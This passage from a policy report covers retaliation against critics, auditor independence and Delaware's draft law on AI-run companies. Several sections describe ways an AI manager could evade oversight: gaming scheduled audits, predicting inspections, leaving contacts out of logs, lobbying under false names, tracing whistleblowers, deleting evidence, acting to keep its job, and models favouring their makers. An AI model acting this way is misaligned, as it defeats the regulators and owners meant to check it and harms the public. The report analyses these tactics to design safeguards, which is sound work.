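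Tyler Shultz, a young employee, took his doubts about the tests to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, and resigned in 2014 after her deputy replied scornfully. His grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was on the company's board and believed Holmes. In 2015 Theranos began to suspect that Tyler Shultz was talking to Carreyrou. When he visited his grandfather to discuss it, two of the company's lawyers were waiting upstairs with a restraining order. They wanted him to admit he had spoken to the reporter, and the company later pressed him to name other sources. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

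Private investigators also watched former employees. Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, received a letter threatening to sue her. It was addressed to a colleague's home where she had been staying only briefly, so she concluded that someone had followed her.

Theranos's lawyer, David Boies, who later joined its board, sent The Wall Street Journal a 23-page letter threatening a lawsuit. Elizabeth Holmes complained to Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the newspaper's parent company and had invested about $125 million in Theranos. Murdoch left the decision to the editors, who published the story in October 2015. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

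The threats partly worked, and some doctors who had criticized the tests to Carreyrou took back their statements. But the Journal could afford a lawsuit, and it had several sources, so silencing one would not have stopped the story. Shultz's family could pay his lawyers. Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, whose inspectors could examine the laboratory themselves instead of relying on her word. A local newspaper with one frightened source might well have dropped the story, and then few people would know about the threats.

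Theranos had no publicly traded shares, so short sellers had no easy way to profit from exposing it. That made its employees more important.

### Companies that fight short sellers

*Go Down Fighting* (Lamont, 2012) studied 266 US companies that publicly fought short sellers between 1977 and 2002. The companies accused short sellers of lying or conspiring, sued them, asked the authorities to investigate them, or tried to stop them from borrowing the companies' shares.

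In the year after a company did any of these things, its shares underperformed the market by an average of 2.34 percentage points per month. Over three years, they fell about 42% relative to the market. The gap remained large after Lamont adjusted for the companies' size, valuation and recent returns. Companies that sued did about as badly as those that only made angry statements.

Solv-Ex said it had a cheap way to extract oil from tar-laden sand. In February 1996 it suggested that shareholders ask for their paper share certificates, which would have taken the shares out of the lending market. The share price rose from about $25 to $35 that month. Solv-Ex also hired private investigators and sued a well-known short seller for spreading false information. It went bankrupt in 1997, and a court later ruled that it had defrauded investors.

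In 1989, officials from three companies complained about short sellers at congressional hearings. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of the companies with fraud, and the SEC found that the third had made false and misleading statements.

This is the best direct evidence that attacking critics is a warning sign, though Lamont was testing whether the attacks keep the share price too high by making short selling harder. He thinks they do, until the price eventually corrects. He accepts that the attacks may also reveal that managers know about bad news, but argues that this alone can't explain why the price takes years to fall.

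Even before the companies attacked anyone, short sellers had on average bet against them more heavily than against 86% of other companies. Lamont did not compare them with companies that faced similar bets and stayed quiet. The short sellers may have been right about both groups. If so, an observer would learn little from an attack that they could not have learned from the short positions.

### When the critic is wrong

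Some critics do lie. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, who had bet against the technology company Emulex, sent a fake press release saying its chief executive had resigned and it would restate its profits. The shares lost more than half their value within minutes. Jakob pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison. Emulex had done nothing wrong and needed the authorities' help.

Such cases seem to be uncommon among investors who criticize companies openly. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026) examined hedge funds' public campaigns against companies and found no evidence that the funds' statements were manipulative. Those funds have reputations to lose, unlike Jakob, who pretended to be the company. Lamont's results also don't look like widespread manipulation, because prices pushed down by lies should recover once the truth comes out, and these kept falling.

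An honest company needs ways to answer false claims, and a law that blocked every lawsuit against a critic would remove one of them. But a company can often answer without suing. Emulex was able to deny the fake press release the same day, and a care-home chain can publish its hospital admissions or invite an inspector.

### Legal protection in 2026

The EU adopted its anti-SLAPP directive, also called the "Daphne Law", in April 2024. It is named after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing 48 abusive legal cases when a car bomb killed her in 2017, according to Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for anti-SLAPP Directive*. The directive lets courts dismiss "manifestly unfounded" claims early (Eunews, 2026) and protects targets against judgments from courts outside the EU.

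The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. It would generally apply if a foreign AI-run company sued a Spanish journalist, but the company's Spanish subsidiary might avoid it by suing over a purely Spanish dispute. The directive doesn't define "manifestly unfounded". EAPIL's *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026), by a group of legal scholars, notes that Ireland's new law defines the term to include claims that abuse the court's process.

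Member states had until May 7, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. By the scholars' count, reported in Mysterium VPN's *The EU Built the Shield*, only six of the 26 countries it applies to had such laws in force. Campaigners who judged how well the laws met the directive were harsher, rating even France and Malta only "Partially Implemented", according to MFRR, a press freedom group. IPI reports that on July 15 the European Commission began proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, and that the cases could end at the European Court of Justice. Ireland is among the 14 despite its new law, because the Commission says it has not received complete laws from any of them.

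Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws, but they vary in strength, and there is no federal one. A company that can choose where to sue may pick a state with a weak law. The UK passed a law for England and Wales in 2023, but it covers only criticism about economic crime. A report on neglected residents would probably fall outside it unless it also alleged something like fraud.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models if they report a catastrophic risk. It would not cover a nurse at a care-home chain that uses an AI manager. The nurse would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower and employment law.

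### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticized it. These were legal demands for evidence, not SLAPPs, but answering them also takes time and lawyers. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas.

Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had campaigned for SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home at dinnertime. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, a critic of the company, reproduces the subpoena's nine requests. Several concern Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and whom OpenAI suspected of backing its critics. But one is for all documents and communications about SB 53, and another is for all of Encode's funding sources. Calvin called this intimidation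 and said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He said OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding Encode because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit. He also said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, that the deputy had called ahead, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin's lawyers objected to the requests for private communications, and he never handed the communications over.

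OpenAI's explanation fits the requests about Musk fairly well, but the others less well. Negotiation may explain why a request is broad, but not why a request about a state bill belonged in a lawsuit over OpenAI's structure. The company also subpoenaed the Midas Project, whose founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, said he had no part in the lawsuit. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned on Musk's side. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator who has worked with several of the nonprofits, called such demands highly unusual and a tax on criticism.

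Some observers thought OpenAI's aggressive outside lawyers had gone too far without much supervision. That is plausible, though Kwon later defended the requests instead of withdrawing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, publicly objected and said he might be risking his career by doing so. The bill became law despite the subpoenas.

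People ran OpenAI and chose its lawyers, and an employee like Achiam could see what they had done and say it was wrong. If an AI manager had sent the same legal demands, the company might have had no employee to notice and object.

### When making a claim costs almost nothing

Samuel Hammond, another critic of the subpoenas, warned that AI companies would soon have fleets of AI lawyers, which could turn justice into a contest over computing power. Nobody has documented an AI-run company suing its critics, but the care-home example shows what could happen if legal claims were cheap to bring.

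Suppose AI cuts the chain's cost of filing a claim from $10,000 to $100. Without an anti-SLAPP law, suing would then be worthwhile if just one critic in 3,000 gave in. With the law, the chain would have to pay the blogger's $20,000 in legal fees whenever a judge dismissed the case early. Even if the chain's own lawyers cost nothing, suing would be worthwhile only if she had more than about a 6% chance of giving in. Making the loser pay therefore becomes much more important, because the critic's legal fees are the one large cost that the chain's AI can't remove.

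That protection works only if the chain has money to pay. The machine corporations that Hoel and Aguirre imagine could file many cases at once through companies with no assets. A critic facing 48 cases, as Caruana Galizia did, would need $960,000 to seek early dismissal of them all, and might never get it back. Courts could reduce this risk by making claimants deposit money before a case goes ahead.

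AI could also help the critic. If it cut the cost of each request from $20,000 to $200, the critic could answer all 48 cases for less than $10,000. Cheap lawsuits are most dangerous when only one side has good AI, or when the critic still needs a human lawyer and the company doesn't. For now, most US courts require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, whom a judge can punish for baseless claims.

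An AI running a company could send threatening letters to every journalist, former employee and inspector who had ever mentioned the company, citing each person's contract or past mistakes. As in the model of bribes and threats, the company gains most when it never has to carry out the threat. But if it sent thousands of letters and never sued, its critics would learn to ignore them, so it might sue a few people to make the rest believe its threats.

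### Fewer people to blow the whistle

A private AI-run company with few human employees would lose two of the groups that uncover fraud. Employees and short sellers together revealed 31.5% of the cases that Dyck and colleagues attributed to someone other than the company's managers and board. The loss in detection could be larger, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists credited with revealing fraud. It could be smaller if customers or regulators would have found some of the same frauds later.

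How many potential whistleblowers are lost when AI runs an organization would depend on the kind of wrongdoing. A care-home chain would still need carers, who would notice injuries and missing staff, but far fewer people would see the accounts. Theranos had hundreds of employees and still worked out who was talking to the press. If only three people at an AI-run chain can see its accounts, an anonymous tip about them would leave only three suspects. An AI manager that reads the company's email could find the source without private investigators.

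The AI might report the fraud itself, as GPT-5.2 tried to do when a fictional chief executive hurt an employee. But whistleblower laws protect people, not AI models. The owners could replace an honest model with a more obedient one, and the public might never learn what the first model had found. A model could also be wrong, and thousands of mistaken reports would waste investigators' time.

Rewards could persuade some of the remaining people, including suppliers, contractors and the engineers who maintain the AI, to speak up. The healthcare evidence suggests that large rewards work, but they are offered mainly for reporting fraud against the government. An engineer who found that an AI manager was deceiving only its owners would usually get no reward unless the owners had promised one in advance.

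## Rules that keep overseers independent and how well they work

If an AI-run company has few employees and no short sellers to expose it, the public will depend more on its auditors, inspectors and regulators. Governments have tried many rules to stop companies from influencing these overseers, such as requiring companies to change auditors or officials to wait before joining a firm they regulated. The best evidence on any such rule comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

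### Auditors the factories didn't choose

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state pollution board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. A proper set of measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably didn't take them all.

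Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have these audits, and they randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
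- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Factories that still chose their own auditors often received false reports. Auditors found 93% of these factories within the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look believable and attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a factory was within the limit in 29% of readings. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

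Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Six months after the last audit, the factories under the new rules also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Honest reports were useful because the board acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of these factories.

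Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. Nobody knows how much random assignment, central payment, higher fees or repeat measurements would achieve alone. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, and without repeat measurements an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The accuracy bonus began a year later, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus started, though something else might have changed at the same time.

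The new audits cost 88% more than the old ones, and the researchers raised the money themselves. A permanent system would need someone to collect the money and assign the auditors, and companies would have a reason to influence whoever did it, a risk the experiment didn't test.

An AI-run factory could shop for a lenient auditor as easily as a human-run one, so the main finding probably still applies. However, auditors arranged their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues note that a factory could turn on its pollution controls just for the visit. An AI manager that controls the machinery could do this every time. The repeat reading two weeks later would then be much higher, so an honest auditor would seem inaccurate and lose the bonus. Unannounced audits would remove most of this problem.

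### Changing auditors and limiting what they sell

Gujarat's old system barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the audit reports were still unreliable. Rotation ends a factory's overly close relationship with one auditor, but it doesn't stop the factory from picking another lenient one.

Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to rotate audit firms when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the final law left this out. Italy has required rotation for decades. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that Italian companies' audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of auditor than later in the auditor's term. If a new auditor needs three years to learn a business, a company that changes auditors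 every ten years spends 30% of its time with an auditor that is still learning, compared with 60% for a company that changes every five years.

Rotation could also widen the gap in experience between an AI manager and its auditors. The AI could remember every question previous auditors had asked, while each new auditor would start from the beginning. The outgoing auditor should therefore pass its files directly to the next one.

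The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 instead restrict the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they check. As described earlier, the evidence that these services bias auditors is mixed, and a ban also deprives auditors of anything they would have learned by advising the company. A company can get around a ban by promising the auditor work after the audit ends, or by having a sister company buy the advice. An AI developer could also offer an evaluator free computing credits, which a ban on evaluators selling services to developers wouldn't cover.

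### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that decides who may audit listed companies, regularly inspects samples of auditors' work, and can investigate and fine them. Some foreign governments wouldn't let it inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than those it couldn't. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways too, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat that auditors are more careful when someone might check their work.

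Inspections are less useful if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will choose. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and used leaked lists of upcoming inspections to improve the paperwork for those audits. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019 for this and other misconduct. An AI-run firm might not need a leak if inspectors chose files by a predictable rule, such as the largest clients or the most recent complaints, because it could work out the rule from past inspections. Random selection is safer because past inspections don't reveal which files will be chosen next.

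### Making officials wait, and sending two examiners

Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, compared US states with and without cooling-off rules for the officials who regulate utilities. In states with these rules, fewer commissioners went on to private-sector jobs, but commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states that passed the rules may already have differed from the others, so the rules may not have caused all of these effects. Still, some loss of expertise is to be expected, since some capable people won't take a public job that restricts their next one.

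US federal law mostly limits former officials' contact with their old agencies, and leaves them free to advise a new employer behind the scenes. That gap matters more when the employer is an AI-run company, because a former inspector could spend a week explaining what each of her old colleagues finds convincing, and the AI could then write to all of them without her contacting anyone herself. A rule for AI-run companies would need to cover advice as well as contact, though secret advice is much harder to detect.

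Another option is to have two agencies take turns examining the same organization. State and federal supervisors alternate in examining many state-chartered US banks, on a schedule the banks don't control. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded these banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, although both applied the same rules. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal examiners. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

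Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners' leniency was related to their greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. They found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained it, so a cooling-off rule would have done little to reduce it.

Alternating examiners makes leniency easier to notice, because someone else soon examines the same bank. But state examiners raised ratings more often, partly reversing the other examiners' downgrades, so a bank could sometimes wait for the easier examiner. An agency that alternated between two evaluators of an AI manager could avoid this by keeping the stricter finding in force until the company fixed the problem.

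### Delaware's draft law

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, shows how a government might oversee companies with AI managers. It would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which has one owner and an AI agent as its manager. AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary program in which companies test something new under supervision and can ask the state to waive some of its rules. The program would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months. An AIC could do almost any lawful business except banking. Read literally, the draft lets AICs deal only with organizations and not with individuals, so a shop like Andon Market wouldn't qualify.

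A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the state's AI commission would hold seats because of their jobs. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the secretary of state would appoint two more members. Because Delaware's governor also appoints the secretary of state, the governor would directly or indirectly choose seven of the ten voting members, and six votes are enough to act. The six members whom the governor and the secretary appoint to the committee could also lose their seats at any time. Four legislators would attend without a vote.

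The two members with AI experience could work for companies that want to join. The draft has no conflict-of-interest or cooling-off rule for committee members, so the public would have to rely on the state's general ethics laws.

Application fees would have to roughly cover the cost of running the program. Applicants pay before the committee decides, so it can reject a company and still keep the fee. But unlike a drug company dealing with the FDA, a company that dislikes Delaware's terms can go elsewhere or keep a human manager in name only. If the committee discouraged applicants, it would have few fees and little to oversee.

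The secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, would chair the committee and either run the program or choose who does. She has also promoted AICs as a source of money for the state. Taxes and fees on companies already supply more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and she told a June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit", Spotlight Delaware reports. Germany's finance ministry had a similar conflict when it promoted Wirecard abroad while supervising BaFin.

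The draft would let the program's administrator demand an AIC's records, suspend its participation and order it dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to think it was breaking the law, going beyond its approved business or harming the state's interests. The owner could appeal only to the committee, whose decisions would be exempt from Delaware's usual judicial review. A company therefore couldn't easily delay its shutdown for years in court, though it might still try a constitutional challenge. The exemption would also make it hard for a competitor or a citizens' group to challenge a decision to admit a dangerous company.

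Outsiders would also struggle to learn whether there was anything to challenge. Quinn notes that many records companies submit to the program would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, so journalists couldn't demand them, though the committee could share them with other agencies, including the state auditor. The committee would have to publish a final report, but only as the program was ending, and the officials who ran the program would be judging their own work. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it would help to have an outside body recheck a random sample of the committee's decisions.

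An AIC could ask for exemptions from state rules, but as a safeguard, the agency that enforces a rule could refuse, and the committee couldn't override the refusal. The AIC would therefore have to win over both the committee and the agency. The agency would have to answer quickly, though, because the administrator has only ten business days to consult it and make a recommendation.

The draft doesn't limit lobbying, donations or other political activity. An AIC could do anything necessary or convenient for its stated purpose, and one that sells bookkeeping to care homes could probably argue that this includes lobbying on accounting rules. The purpose doesn't have to be commercial, so someone could also propose an AIC for political advocacy. The committee could refuse to admit it or attach conditions, and the administrator could dissolve an AIC for acting against "public policy", but the AIC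 might be lobbying the officials who make these decisions.

### The supporters' case and the questions from Congress

Supporters of the AIC, Delaware's proposed legal entity for AI agents, say agents are already making deals and customers don't know whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the subcommittee that worked on the draft, noted that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would fail and the business would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. An AIC, by contrast, would have capital that a customer could claim, a log of its activities and a state official who could shut it down. The program would also give legislators evidence before they wrote a permanent law.

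This is a reasonable argument for a trial, but the most worrying companies might never apply. A firm that wanted to avoid responsibility could stay offshore, so the program might mainly show how cautious companies behave when they know the state is monitoring them.

Nay, who tested GPT-3.5 as a lobbyist in 2023, now runs the legal AI company Norm Ai. The company leads the public-private partnership developing what he and Patibanda-Sanchez call the framework for industry engagement with AICs. Delaware's legislature had asked the state's AI commission for a draft bill, and the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that its subcommittee was working with a group Patibanda-Sanchez had formed. The bill's principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at a Delaware firm. Spotlight Delaware couldn't establish whether any large company or lobbying group had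 asked for the plan.

States normally consult people who understand a new technology. But a company that helps design the rules, and may later sell services to the businesses they cover, has an interest in making the program large and permanent. An official who has published an article with that company's chief executive may find it harder to reject the program's applicants.

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he also warned of federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Ars Technica article, adds that Comer worried about regulatory capture by companies that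 want to keep out competitors. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, criticized the liability protection as too generous. An AIC's owner wouldn't owe the company's debts as long as the company had enough capital, except in cases of fraud, willful lawbreaking or business that the owner should have known was outside the company's purpose.

The governor's office said it was reviewing Comer's letter. A legislator on the subcommittee has said the General Assembly won't consider the bill until 2027, so lawmakers have time to add the missing rules.

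### A human who answers for the company

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable person who really controls it. Delaware's draft requires less, because the owner can be another company. That company must name an individual to act for it, but the draft attaches no particular liability to the role. An AIC couldn't directly own another AIC, but it might be able to own an ordinary company that owns one.

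As Hoel and Aguirre concede, a company could get around a stricter rule by paying someone to pose as the person in charge. A regulator could make this harder by limiting how many companies one person can answer for, and by holding unannounced drills in which that person has to stop the AI within an hour. Delaware's draft would require applicants to swear that they can shut down their AI agent, but it doesn't require anyone to test this. Someone paid to pose as the person in charge could still pass a drill by learning how to stop the AI, without knowing when it should be stopped, so the regulator should also question the person about recent decisions without the AI's help.

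### Logs of contact with overseers

A rule could require an AI-run organization to record every message, meeting and payment involving an overseer. Delaware's draft would partly do this by requiring the AI to document each action in a signed record and the owner to keep the test's business records for at least two years after the company left the program. The draft defines records to include everything the AI receives or produces. It would also presume that an AI intended the foreseeable results of its actions, which would help with proving intent from billions of documents.

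The AI could still leave contacts with an agency out of its log. The agency could catch this by keeping its own record and checking a sample of it against the company's log. Suppose the company contacts the agency 10,000 times a year and the agency checks 100 of those contacts. If the company left out 5% of them, the agency would have a 99% chance of finding at least one omission. If it left out only 0.5%, the chance would be 39%. The agency should therefore check every contact with senior officials and sample the rest.

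Matching the two records wouldn't reveal messages that the AI sent through a trade association or under a false name, as Mona did in Stockholm. The rule would need to cover anyone who contacts an overseer at the company's request, and officials would need to ask unfamiliar correspondents who is paying them. Recording every contact would also expose employees who need to report problems to an inspector in secret, so the log should cover the organization's own contacts but not its workers' private ones.

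### Limits on political activity

Governments could limit what AI-run companies spend on politics. In the US, a broad limit might not survive in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the government can't restrict companies' independent spending on elections. A state might have more room to make a limit the condition for forming a special, optional type of company, but courts sometimes reject conditions that require people to give up a constitutional right.

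A company could get around a spending limit by paying its profits to the owner, who could then donate them personally, or by going through a trade association or a charity. Publishing indirect payments would help with those routes, but a limit in dollars would not stop the cheapest AI lobbying. If a letter costs five cents, a company with a $50,000 limit could send a million.

A narrower rule might work better. It could require an AI manager to get its owner's written approval before each campaign to influence any rule about AI managers or any decision about its own overseers. The company could still argue about taxes or building permits without this approval, and regulators would still receive useful information about its business. The AI might evade the rule by describing a campaign as something else or by giving the owner a misleading briefing. Someone outside the AI's control should therefore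 explain each proposal to the owner, including the arguments against it.

### Overseers whom someone else chooses and pays

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for any of these proposals. A government could charge every AI-run organization a fee, put the money into a common fund and assign evaluators at random. A second group would repeat part of the evaluators' work without warning. If that group repeated a random 20% of results, as in Gujarat, an evaluator who invented five results would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them rechecked.

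Only a few organizations can test advanced AI, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Random assignment achieves little if there are three evaluators and all hope for work from the same developer. An AI manager could also try to influence whoever assigns the evaluators, or control what the evaluator sees. The fund should therefore ban evaluators from taking other work from the companies they might test, and evaluators should get records from banks, hospitals and customers as well as from the AI.

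A company that still disliked its evaluator could register in another state or country. Governments could prevent this by applying the rule wherever a company does business. A chain with care homes in Ohio would then get an evaluator from Ohio's fund even if it were registered in the Marshall Islands.

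## Telling entrenchment from ordinary political activity

A rule requiring an AI manager to get its owners' approval before campaigning about its own oversight works only if someone can recognize such a campaign. Political activity alone is weak evidence of one, because so many companies are politically active. In a sample of 836 US companies, *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found that 78% had filed at least one federal lobbying report between 2008 and 2025, and 74% had made a political contribution over roughly the same period.

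### The case for corporate politics and the case against it

Companies have a right to petition the government, and they know things that lawmakers need to know. A care-home chain can tell a state how many night nurses it would have to hire under a new staffing rule, and perhaps nobody else can. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* formalizes this argument in a model where an industry can pull a regulator toward its own view in two ways. One produces only influence, while the other also produces information that reduces uncertainty about policy. Making the regulator immune to influence is generally not the best choice, because the hope of influence gives the industry a reason to produce the information.

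The opposing argument is that the scale of corporate political activity can do harm even if each company is honest. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* cites the imbalance Stigler described, which leaves many industry efforts unopposed. Dickinson adds that a rush to regulate a new technology can make this worse, because lawmakers get their expertise from dominant companies that have a stake in the outcome.

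Both arguments can be true of the same campaign. An overseer looking for entrenchment has the narrower task of checking whether anyone can still correct, replace or shut down the organization afterward.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim quarreling with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but it is not enough to convict him.

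In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but it only shows what one interested observer expected to happen.

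Carpenter and Moss say that a claim of capture should do three things:

- state what the public interest is, in a way that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a care home chain with an AI manager asks a state agency to inspect homes every three years instead of every year, and the agency later makes the change. The chain's savings would show only that it had a motive. To prove capture, a critic would have to explain why yearly inspections serve the public better, then show that the chain knowingly pushed the agency away from them and that the agency probably would not have changed the schedule without that pressure.

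The first step, defining the public interest, is often the hardest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using laws that Congress has passed and courts have upheld as one statement of it. This works when an industry has distorted how an agency applies a law, but not when the industry got the law it wanted. For example, FirstEnergy's subsidy would appear to serve the public interest if judged against House Bill 6, because that law granted the subsidy.

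Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture depends on the industry's intent rather than the regulator's. BaFin's officials may have believed that short sellers were attacking Wirecard, but Marsalek's invented story would still count as intent and action by the company. The short-selling ban alone would not meet the definition, however, because it also requires regulation to move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly.

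Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, since companies hide their intentions. That is reasonable for scholars, who can wait for more evidence, but an overseer may have to act before an organization becomes too hard to correct. Because entrenchment depends on effects, an overseer could step in without proving intent, and consider intent only when deciding whom to punish.

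### What AI logs could add about intent

An AI manager may write down its reasons, as the models in Rivasseau's test often did before deleting evidence. This gives investigators more than they usually get from a human executive. But an AI's written reasons can be incomplete or false, so investigators can't rule out a bad motive just because none appears in the log.

Rerunning a decision with copies of the AI could reveal more. Suppose investigators give 100 copies the chain's records and tell half of them that a different AI will take over next month. If 20 of the 50 copies that expect to stay propose cutting the inspectors' budget, but only 5 of the 50 that expect to be replaced do, the AI probably proposes the cut partly to keep its job. Nobody has run this test on an AI manager.

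Even clear evidence of a bias may not show where it came from. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other AI models scored how favorable each answer was. After adjusting for some models being kinder, and some stories milder, than others, they found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favored their own makers. On a scale where 1 would mean total favoritism, xAI's models scored 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

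The paper offers three explanations for the bias. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, or it may have caused the bias by accident, for example by training them on its employees' writing. Or the models may have developed the goal themselves. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, although the first would be the company's fault and the third would be a failure of control. The four companies' newest models were the least biased, which could be progress or could mean they were better at noticing a test.

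### Catalogues of AI-industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academic research and nine information management. These counts show which channels the experts worry about, but not how often companies use them or why.

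In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 "capture mechanisms", from bribery and lobbying to hyping a technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, most commonly attempts to shape public debate and attempts to get around the law. Companies most often justified themselves by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read and who labeled them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a discussion group of researchers, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people labeled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

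Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say it can't show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. It also can't show intent. An executive who says that regulation stifles innovation may be trying to weaken a regulator or may simply believe it, and the study's catalogue would record the statement the same way in both cases.

The biggest gap for an overseer is the lack of a comparison group, because a behavior is a useful sign only if ordinary companies do it less. For example, Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work in comments on federal AI policy more than others did, but found no reliable difference between them and universities, governments or civil society groups. Without that comparison, it might seem suspicious that about half of businesses' comments do this. An overseer can use a catalogue to decide where to look, but to learn what a finding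 means, someone would have to apply the same labels to news about an industry that nobody suspects.

### Six questions to ask about a campaign

An overseer who finds an AI-run organization trying to influence policy could ask the following questions. They come from the cases and research described so far, and nobody has tested them on AI-run organizations.

| Question | What it could detect | How it could mislead |
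|---|---|---|
| Is the target a policy or the overseer itself? | An attempt to weaken the people who check the organization | A change in policy can weaken an overseer too |
| Did the principals approve it, using information the AI didn't control? | An AI acting without its owners | The owners may want to capture the regulator |
| Is it public and under the organization's own name? | Deception of outsiders | A harmful campaign can be completely open |
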